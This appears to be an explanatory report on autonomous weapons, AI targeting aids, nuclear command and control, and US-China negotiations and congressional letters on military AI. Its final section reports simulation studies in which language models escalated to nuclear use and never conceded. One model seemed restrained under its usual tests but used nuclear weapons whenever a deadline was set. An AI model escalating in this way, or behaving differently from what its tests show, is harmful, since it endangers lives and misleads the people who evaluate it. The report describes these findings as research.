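# Autonomous weapons and military AI in talks between the United States and China

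## What are autonomous weapons and military decision-support systems?

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A decision-support system is software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions to a commander, who then decides. Armed forces already use both. Since 2023 the United States and China have discussed on and off whether humans must stay in control when their militaries use artificial intelligence (AI). Human control here means that a person makes, or can prevent, a decision to use force. Governments disagree about how much involvement that takes, and it helps to ask which part of an attack they mean.

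### One attack, step by step

Every military has its own scheme for planning attacks. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published schemes into a cycle in which a force sets its goals, lists targets, carries out the mission and assesses the result. In practice the phases overlap, and a force may return to earlier ones. The process for a single target can be described in five steps: detect, identify, decide, strike and assess.

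Suppose a brigade is hunting a mobile missile launcher in farmland. If people do all the work, a drone crew watches video until someone notices a shape under netting. An analyst compares it with pictures of known vehicles and concludes that it is a launcher and not a timber lorry. The commander weighs destroying it against the danger to a nearby farmhouse, picks a weapon and gives the order to fire. A gun crew fires, and the analyst checks new video to see what the shells hit. Machines can take over most of these tasks, to different degrees.

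| Step | Manual | AI recommends | Human can only veto | Weapon selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew watches the video | Software scans all the video and flags shapes | Sensors scan the area while a supervisor watches a screen | Sensors scan the area |
| Identify | Analyst recognises the launcher | Software suggests a label, analyst checks it | Software matches the shape to a stored profile | Software matches the shape to a stored profile |
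| Decide | Commander orders the attack | Commander accepts, changes or rejects a proposed attack | Attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it | Commander chose the type of target, the area and the duration before launch |
| Strike | Crew aims and fires | Crew fires | Weapon fires | Weapon fires |
| Assess | Analyst studies new pictures | Software compares pictures, analyst checks | Supervisor checks and can switch the system off | People learn the result afterwards |

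The versions differ most in what the human decides. When a supervisor has a veto, the strike goes ahead unless they object, so a distracted supervisor has in effect approved it. When a weapon selects its own target, the commander still makes a real decision, but a general one, such as to attack anything in a valley that looks like a launcher during the next hour. Nobody decides whether to attack a particular vehicle, so the weapon will hit a timber lorry that fits the profile. A person takes part in all four versions, so a promise that a human will be "involved" in an attack could fit any of them.

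Specialists describe the human role in an attack as being in, on or out of a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines these terms. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target after launch. With a human *on* the loop, an operator watches the weapon and can halt an attack. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention. A manual attack and an attack recommended by software both count as "in the loop", because the terms cover only who picks the final target, not how the options reached that person.

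### Weapons that select their own targets

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains how a weapon "selects" a target. People give the weapon a "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Its sensors measure heat, movement, sound or radio signals, and a match with the profile triggers the attack. This process doesn't require AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a mine responds to whatever sets it off. The ICRC also insists that the decision to launch an attack always belongs to a human, because the laws of war place their duties on people.

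A ship's close-in defence gun is a familiar example of a weapon with a human on the loop. It shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they would hit, when a sailor who had to approve each burst would probably be too late. The crew therefore lets the gun fire automatically but can cancel or suspend an attack.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, it has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The manufacturer describes the Harpy as fully autonomous. Another Congressional Research Service paper lists China among the countries Israel has exported it to.

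Autonomous weapons are not new. According to the ICRC, militaries have so far generally used them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships rather than people, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can step in. Mines are a harmful exception to this pattern. The ICRC worries that these limits will weaken as militaries add AI, swarms and offensive loitering munitions. One possible sign of this is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Just Security describes reports that it can use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, even when jamming has cut the radio link.

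A weapon's hardware often doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun use the American Patriot air-defence system to show that the category can depend on settings, orders and rules of engagement. In the Patriot's manual mode, the operator launches the attack, while in its "auto-fire" mode, the system attacks the selected target independently. A change of policy could also turn the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, into an autonomous weapon. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

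It is not always clear whether a human has selected a weapon's targets. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. The Pentagon's rules allow a human to select a "specific target group" but do not make clear how narrowly the human must define it. There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon that would settle such cases. The American definition covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

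### Software that advises the commander

Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces them from early programs built on complex decision trees to current systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* includes among their tasks proposing targets, calculating an attack's expected collateral damage and suggesting a course of action. An autonomous weapon operates during a mission, whereas militaries can use decision-support software at almost any stage, from the first list of targets to the damage assessment.

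The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), such a system takes in sensor reports, images, intelligence, weather and the positions of friendly units, and connects them in a shared store of knowledge. It uses that store to produce information for each user. For example, an officer who directs artillery might see the likely threats, their order of priority and the units best placed to fire. The software can also automate some steps in carrying out a decision, such as drafting and sending orders. In 2022, 20 people in an army corps with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By March 2026, every US combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

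Decision-support systems may use chatbot technology next. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) relays a defence official's account of how staff might enter possible targets into a generative AI system, ask it to rank them, and then vet the recommendations.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or sometimes days. Both statements can be true, because a person still makes the formal decision, but with less time, about more targets, and using material that software has already sifted.

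Speed matters because waiting often improves the information about a target. Another hour of video might show a family returning to the farmhouse. Blanchard and Bruun point out that faster decisions let a force carry out more attacks before anyone discovers that civilians are present, and leave people less opportunity to check the software's output.

The volume of targets adds to the strain. Cooper's predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, told ABC 17 News that Central Command had built a system able to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it against Iran. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, and staff may have studied some targets long before, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone looked at a given target. If ten teams split the targets and worked around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target.

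Framing is harder to notice. Commanders want these systems because they cannot read everything, so the systems have to leave things out. Someone decides what confidence level the software must reach before it flags a vehicle, what goes at the top of the list and whether a nearby farmhouse appears on the same screen. A commander who looks at a ranked list of twelve launchers will tend to ask which to hit first, and may not ask whether the fourth is a launcher at all. This can happen even when the software works as designed. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, makes it worse.

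In the worst case, the officer passively approves what the decision-support system recommends, and the system in effect works as an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun see that danger in Gospel, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets. Humans reportedly still authorise each strike, but the system is geared towards moving quickly from recommendation to attack. In September 2026, witnesses similarly warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

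The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision-support software, properly used, may still reduce civilian harm. A tired analyst without software can also miss the farmhouse. The practical test is whether the officer has the time, evidence and authority to reject a recommendation, and whether officers sometimes do.

The two technologies also fail in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something intervenes. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, it harms someone only if a person believes it and acts on it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly argues that framing matters a great deal when people use decision support, but may have no effect on a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. A rule that a person must approve every strike would therefore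 stop a Harpy from choosing its own radar target, but would do little for the officer with 14 minutes and a ranked list.

### Nuclear command and control

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch, officers judge whether it is real, and a leader decides whether to respond. A pledge to keep the launch order entirely under human control would still allow AI to be used at the warning stage, for instance to estimate how likely it is that a signal is a missile.

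### Four kinds of arrangement

One way governments can restrain military AI is to agree on a *ban*, which rules out a type of weapon or a way of using it. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty with two bans, one on autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and one on autonomous weapons that target people.

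A *limit* leaves the weapon legal but restricts its use. It might confine an autonomous weapon to certain targets, a stretch of sea or an hour of operation, or require that a supervisor be able to switch it off. The ICRC (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limit the rest to attacking things that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

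A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk that one side misreads the other, without restricting any weapons. Examples include advance notice of exercises, exchanges of information and hotlines. If a software fault sent an American drone towards a Chinese ship, the Americans could use a hotline to explain the fault before the ship's captain had to guess their intent.

A *political statement* records what governments intend without legally binding them. The US State Department issued one in November 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. A political statement can contain a ban or a limit. If two presidents announced that a human would approve every strike, that would be a limit, but neither country would be legally required to keep to it.

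## What do members of Congress want the president to raise with China, and why?

In the days before Xi Jinping's meeting with Donald Trump in Washington on September 24, 2026, three groups of Democrats in Congress wrote to the administration about AI. Only one letter was mainly about weapons. The other two were about the safety of powerful AI models in general, so Trump could have granted much of what their signers wanted while saying little about drones or missiles.

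### What the lawmakers ask for

Representative Ted Lieu of California and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts made the narrowest request. In a letter dated 15 September, quoted at length in *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) by the Indian news agency IANS, they urged Trump to get Xi to commit China to keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote. They argued that the United States already follows this rule and that China should too, but they didn't accuse China of having let software make launch decisions.

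On 23 September, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes two of their demands that bear on weapons, "enforcing human control over the use of autonomous systems" and "technological verification" of any agreement. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), the senators pointed out that both countries are putting AI into autonomous and uncrewed military systems. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. They cited as a precedent the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which two hostile powers agreed on ways to check each other's compliance.

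The members' wording leaves negotiators to define the key terms. "Autonomous systems" could include a surveillance drone or a program that writes code. "Human control" could mean anything from approving each shot to holding a veto.

Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote on 18 September to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rather than to Trump. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims: shared standards and "red lines" for AI safety, a standing channel for AI emergencies, action on the spread of advanced capabilities to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers. The dangers named in the published excerpt are mostly civilian, such as an engineered pathogen or a cyberattack on infrastructure.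 But the representatives also want to "reduce risks of miscalculation", and a channel for reporting "anomalous events" would be useful if a naval drone went astray.

Some Republicans also want talks. On the day of the summit, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of House members, announced a letter to Trump from its AI working group and its co-chairs, Democrat Tom Suozzi and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick. They called for coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences when anyone uses AI to attack American infrastructure.

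Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had set out a more guarded position in May, during the week of Trump's trip to Beijing. He was responding to Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic with advanced hacking abilities. *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces in full his letter to five senior officials, in which he called it "wholly appropriate" to discuss AI with China. But he wanted a narrow agenda, and he dismissed the idea of a "grand bargain" or an equivalent of arms control as naive. He mentions military AI mainly as an area where models will become more capable and the government needs to be able to assess them. He doesn't propose that either country limit its weapons.

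Other lawmakers have gone to China themselves. In September 2025 Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, led two fellow Democrats and one Republican to Beijing, the first visit by a House delegation since 2019. They met Premier Li Qiang and Defence Minister Dong Jun, and Smith called for more regular contact between the two armed forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* cites an April 2026 South China Morning Post report that the Republican senator Steve Daines would take another bipartisan group to Shanghai and Beijing to help prepare for Trump's visit.

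| Date | Who | Party | Addressee | On weapons | On verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Smith and three other House members | Both | Chinese leaders, in person | Regular contact between the two militaries | A visit, with no written demand |
| 13 May 2026 | Banks | Republican | Bessent, Rubio, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and two White House officials | Military AI is an area to assess and to lead in; no limits proposed | Expects China to cheat; thinks AI harder to monitor than nuclear arms |
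| 15 September 2026 | Lieu and Markey | Democratic | Trump | Humans must control nuclear launch decisions | Seeks Xi's commitment; no checks in the published passages |
| 18 September 2026 | Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and 26 others | Democratic | Rubio and Bessent | No weapon named in the published aims or excerpt; "miscalculation" is | Not among the published aims |
| 23 September 2026 | Van Hollen and 16 others | Democratic | Trump | Human control over autonomous systems, with concern about military use | Technical means of checking compliance |
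| 24 September 2026 | Suozzi, Fitzpatrick and the caucus's AI working group | Both | Trump | The announced requests concern testing, incidents and cyberattacks | Not among the announced requests |

Two other appeals from members of Congress do not focus on weapons. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona was gathering signatures for a letter urging Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted the May summit to bring progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* defines as an artificial mind smarter than any human and beyond human control.

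### Do their reasons hold up?

Lieu and Markey appeal to fairness, arguing that if the United States keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches, it can ask China to do the same without giving anything up. This is a good reason to ask, but the gain may be small because Xi has already said something very similar. In 2024, he and President Joe Biden both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though this was not a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes. Repeating the statement would mainly show that it still held under a new American president, so a more precise or binding version would add more.

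The argument also depends on American law, which barely addresses the subject outside the nuclear field. In a June letter written with two other groups, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop an AI-enabled weapon from selecting and killing a person without real human control. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define the phrase, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. So when the 17 senators ask for human control over autonomous systems, they want China to accept a rule that Congress has not clearly imposed on American forces, and Chinese negotiators would probably notice.

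A second argument is that talks could help prevent misunderstandings. Meeks and his colleagues wrote that the two countries building the most capable AI have "no reliable means to inform one another" of risks. Smith made a related case for contact between the militaries, arguing that if a stray American drone alarmed the captain of a Chinese ship, a call might persuade the captain to wait.

A channel requires little trust because each side can test it by using it, and a caller who gets no answer has lost only a little time. A call can help when a captain has ten minutes to think, but not when his ship's defences fire automatically after ten seconds. A channel therefore works best alongside a rule that keeps people involved in the decision. The two governments announced a line for AI incidents later that month, which meets part of the House members' request.

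The third argument concerns the pressure to automate. The 17 senators warned about a race to build ever more powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and the same logic applies to weapons. If American commanders expect Chinese drones to fire without waiting for approval, and an American operator needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, the commanders have a reason to stop requiring the operator's approval. Chinese commanders who foresee this have a reason to do the same. A mutual promise to keep requiring human approval could relieve the pressure on both sides.

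Of the three, this argument depends most on verification. A navy that kept its operators while its rival quietly removed them might lose ships, so a promise that neither side can check does little to change what commanders prepare for. This may be why the senators ask for technical verification and Lieu and Markey apparently don't. The United States has reasons to keep a president in charge of nuclear launches whatever China does, but giving up a faster drone is a sacrifice if China cheats.

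### From letters to law

Lieu and Markey have been working on this since 2023, when they introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act with the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck. The bill would have barred the government from spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control" (TechYes). The Washington Times (2023) reported that four Republican representatives supported it. To promote the bill, Markey and Lieu helped screen a short film on Capitol Hill in which faulty AI sets off an escalating conflict between the United States and China.

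Congress did not pass the bill, but Lieu and Markey got a softer provision into the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law through which Congress sets defence policy. They describe this provision, section 1638, as requiring that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" or the principle of keeping a human in the loop. As they describe it, the provision states how AI ought to be used, whereas the 2023 bill would have cut off money for a specific act. The provision may also apply to more situations. If warning software falsely reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have given the order, but one could argue that AI had compromised a safeguard.

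The next attempt came in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the military from using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

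For other weapons, the committee tried to define the Pentagon's phrase about human judgment. A human operator would need to be able to supervise the system and stop it. The system would need to have a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. Its testing office would have to establish that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

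How strict the committee's rules would be depends on how the Pentagon applied them. They are looser than the rule Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for, which would have required a human to approve each target, with enough time and information to exercise real judgment. A ship's close-in defence gun would probably comply. A weapon like the Russian V2U seems less likely to, since nobody could supervise it once jamming had cut its radio link. In the same draft, the senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, so they were not trying to keep such weapons out of the arsenal.

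The draft's politics differ from those of the letters. Its text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as ensuring that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. Two weeks earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told Air Force cadets that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". Republicans thus seem fairly comfortable with a rule about human judgment for American forces, but they may not support promising one to China.

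None of this was law in the autumn of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the NDAA in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), but the two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. By late September, the bill had been delayed until after the November elections. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still argued for including limits. As late as 12 November, Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure from the bill (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

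### What Congress can compel

Congress has power over the US side of any agreement. It can refuse money for a type of weapon, set conditions on its use and require the Pentagon to report on it. It can also restrict what American companies sell to China. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The president can veto an ordinary bill, but a two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides the veto.

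The president conducts diplomacy, so Congress can't make him raise a subject with Xi or tell him what to concede. American law also doesn't bind the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. A letter from members of Congress has no legal force, so the president can ignore it. The Democrats who wrote to Trump in September 2026 were in the minority in both chambers, so they couldn't schedule a vote on their proposals if he turned them down.

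Letters can still bring an idea to officials' attention and give them some political cover. In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That resembles part of what the senators had requested two months earlier. This doesn't show that their letter had any influence, because the administration had its own reasons to discuss AI and Xi had made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

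A statute would help the negotiations more than another letter would. An American negotiator could point to a published rule that the next defence secretary couldn't quietly rewrite. The statute would also answer the objection that the United States is asking China to accept a limit it has not accepted itself.

### The case for controlling chips first

Many lawmakers think the government should first keep advanced chips out of China. In October 2025, before an earlier meeting between Trump and Xi, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Catherine Cortez Masto led ten other senators in a letter to Trump, according to Senate Democrats. The Office of Senator Cortez Masto's *Letter to POTUS re PRC Trade Negotiations* (2025) shows that autonomous weapons were central to their complaint that the administration had lifted controls on AI chips that China could use for such weapons, for surveillance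 and for faster battlefield decisions. Schumer's group brought up military AI as a reason not to sell China the chips, rather than as a reason to negotiate, as Van Hollen's group had.

The argument is roughly that nobody can build or run the best AI models without large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States is ahead in chips. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) credits the first Trump administration's controls on chipmaking equipment with denying China the tools to make leading-edge chips itself. Keeping chips out of China denies them to the PLA whether or not Xi keeps his promises. A promise of human control, however, concerns software and procedures inside China's armed forces. If the United States gave up chip controls in exchange for that promise, it might never be able to check whether China was keeping it. Coons made this point before the May summit,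 warning against giving "away the store in negotiations in exchange for fig leaves", as quoted in NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit*.

The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026) says that Beijing wants looser controls on advanced chips, and accuses Trump of being willing to make major concessions. Several senators therefore want to put the controls into law, so that a president can't bargain them away so easily. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes two bills that Republicans agreed to attach to the NDAA. One, by Republican Tom Cotton, would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to tell the government if their chips had been diverted. A House committee approved a similar version 42–0. The other, by Republican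 Pete Ricketts with Schumer and two more senators, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary nations. The talks that Van Hollen proposed have far less Republican support.

In response, the White House says it already runs the strictest export controls in modern history. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its products, and that sales in China of the H200, an older processor, made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Nvidia profits from these sales, and advanced chips have also reached China through third countries, where the company may not know who ends up with them. Industry groups argue that Cotton's bill would make foreign customers distrust American products, which could well be true but has little bearing on the military danger.

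A better reply is that chip controls don't address some of the worst dangers. The Harpy is decades older than today's AI chips, and a landmine needs no chip. A country could probably automate a nuclear launch with old computers. Chip controls also can't stop a captain from misjudging what a drone is doing. Advanced chips matter more for decision-support systems, so controls might slow the PLA's work on those without doing much about its simpler autonomous weapons.

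Many lawmakers also want both talks with China and controls on chip exports. Ben Ray Luján signed both the 2025 letter about chips and Van Hollen's letter. Meeks and Gabe Amo, who both signed the House letter, had objected to the administration's plan to sell H200 chips to China. They insisted that the United States keep China from getting advanced AI chips, in a letter quoted in *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips*, from the Office of Representative Amo. McGuire, who ran policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, similarly favours focused talks combined with maximum pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. The two policies conflict only if China demands looser controls in return for talks, or if Trump offers them.

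### Can the United States deal with a government it distrusts?

Other lawmakers distrust China because of its record. Banks wrote that supporters of arms control with China ignore the Communist Party's "long history of deception" and its failure to keep international commitments. He added that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and that America's adversaries have often broken nuclear agreements. Democrats have similar doubts. Ron Wyden complained during the September summit that China had broken "nearly every trade promise it has made", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). In May, ten other Democratic senators had called dialogue important but said that Trump's Beijing summit achieved nothing that mattered to Americans, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*.

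Daines answers that the relationship is "too big to fail", because the two countries are the world's largest military powers and its leading competitors in AI. That is a reason to keep talking, but it doesn't make a promise more reliable. An opinion piece in Townhall (2026) tries to make the case for cooperation without relying on trust. It argues that a dangerous AI system from a Chinese company threatens Beijing as well as Washington, so both governments have a selfish reason to cooperate. This argument works well for accidents and for AI that escapes its developers' control, but less well for weapons, because a faster drone that China keeps secret threatens the United States and helps China. With weapons, the two governments share this kind of interest only in avoiding a war that neither wants.

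Banks suggests sorting the proposals by whether each would serve American interests "even if we knew the PRC may cheat". If one does, the United States should adopt it anyway, and may as well invite China to do the same.

Lieu and Markey's request passes the test easily. The test doesn't quite fit a crisis channel, which works only if both governments use it, but the United States loses little if China doesn't answer. A pause in developing advanced AI fails in Banks's view, because he wants America to be the first to build systems that can improve AI by themselves. Human control over conventional weapons is harder to judge. If keeping a person in the decision mostly slows American forces down, it would be reckless to accept the rule without proof that China was following it. If it mostly prevents mistakes, such as attacks on the wrong target or a clash that neither government wanted, the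 United States gains from the rule even when China cheats. The Senate committee's draft is closer to the second view, because it would require human supervision of American weapons without waiting for a Chinese promise.

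## Could military AI start or widen a war by mistake?

How much a country gains from keeping people in charge of its weapons depends partly on how likely machines are to start or widen a war by mistake. This could happen in at least four ways. A weapon could mistake an airliner or a friendly jet for an enemy. Two automated forces could react to each other faster than people can intervene. A commander could trust a bad recommendation. Or one side could mistake the other's accident for a deliberate act. A single incident might combine several of these. For example, software on an American destroyer might label a Chinese patrol plane as a missile, an officer might accept the label and fire, and Beijing might conclude that Washington has decided to fight.

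Armed forces have made many identification errors in real wars, but most of the evidence on bad advice comes from simulations and surveys.

### Mistaken targets

The Patriot, an American air-defence system with an "auto-fire" mode, mistakenly targeted friendly aircraft three times within two weeks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a battery locked on to an American F-16, as SpaceNews recounts. The following week, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq, killing the pilot.

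The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, studied the Patriot system's performance for ten months. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, American forces had expected heavy missile attacks, so they gave the batteries a good deal of autonomy to let them react in time. The crews had to trust the software, and its automated functions helped to cause the errors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant, describes a mixture of human and machine failures.

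In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriot batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any plane overhead had to be American or British. An officer with a minute to think could have used that fact, but software that classifies radar tracks could use it only if someone had written it into the rules. After the loss of the F/A-18, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

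Forces still make such errors. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement and shot it down (New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI systems*). Both crew members ejected safely.

None of these errors widened a war, but the Americans had hit only their own forces and an ally's. Britain had good reason to believe that the downing of its Tornado was a mistake, and China would have less reason to believe the same about one of its own aircraft. The Patriot's record is therefore good evidence that highly automated weapons misidentify aircraft, even with trained crews, but weak evidence about how a rival would respond. False alarms in nuclear early-warning systems are similar errors with far worse possible consequences.

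### Machines reacting to machines

When the Patriot battery locked on to the F-16, the pilot treated it as a threat and destroyed the battery's radar. The pilot and the battery's crew were on the same side, and each reacted sensibly to what their instruments indicated. A person flew the F-16, but an uncrewed aircraft programmed to attack any radar that locked on to it would have done the same thing. If the battery had also been firing automatically, the fight would have started without anyone deciding to start it.

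A Chinese drone boat might be programmed to close in on anything that follows it, and an American one to fire a warning burst at anything that comes within 500 metres. Neither rule is very aggressive by itself, but together they could lead to gunfire soon after the boats meet, and each boat's log would show that the other had provoked it. Engineers could test their own boat thoroughly and still miss this, because they can't run it against the other country's secret software. A supervisor who can stop the boat helps only if he or she has time to understand the exchange before it is over.

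This argument describes how such systems could interact but doesn't estimate how often they would. Games that AI models have played against each other provide some evidence that the pairing matters.

### What language models recommend

Most research on AI advice in a crisis uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

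In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gave this figure for nuclear threats, but the paper reports it for actual use as well. In 76 percent of the games, the models escalated to threatening strategic strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

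In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost to both rivals. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne suspects that training had raised the model's threshold for intensifying or widening the conflict without stopping it from doing so. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it very restrained.

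The models' behavior also depended on their opponent. Two copies of Claude fought to a knockout in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. If the same is true of military software, testing each country's system separately won't show how the two behave together.

A much larger test followed in August 2026. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had eight American and Chinese models choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios. About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model could escalate. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 percent, depending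 on the model.

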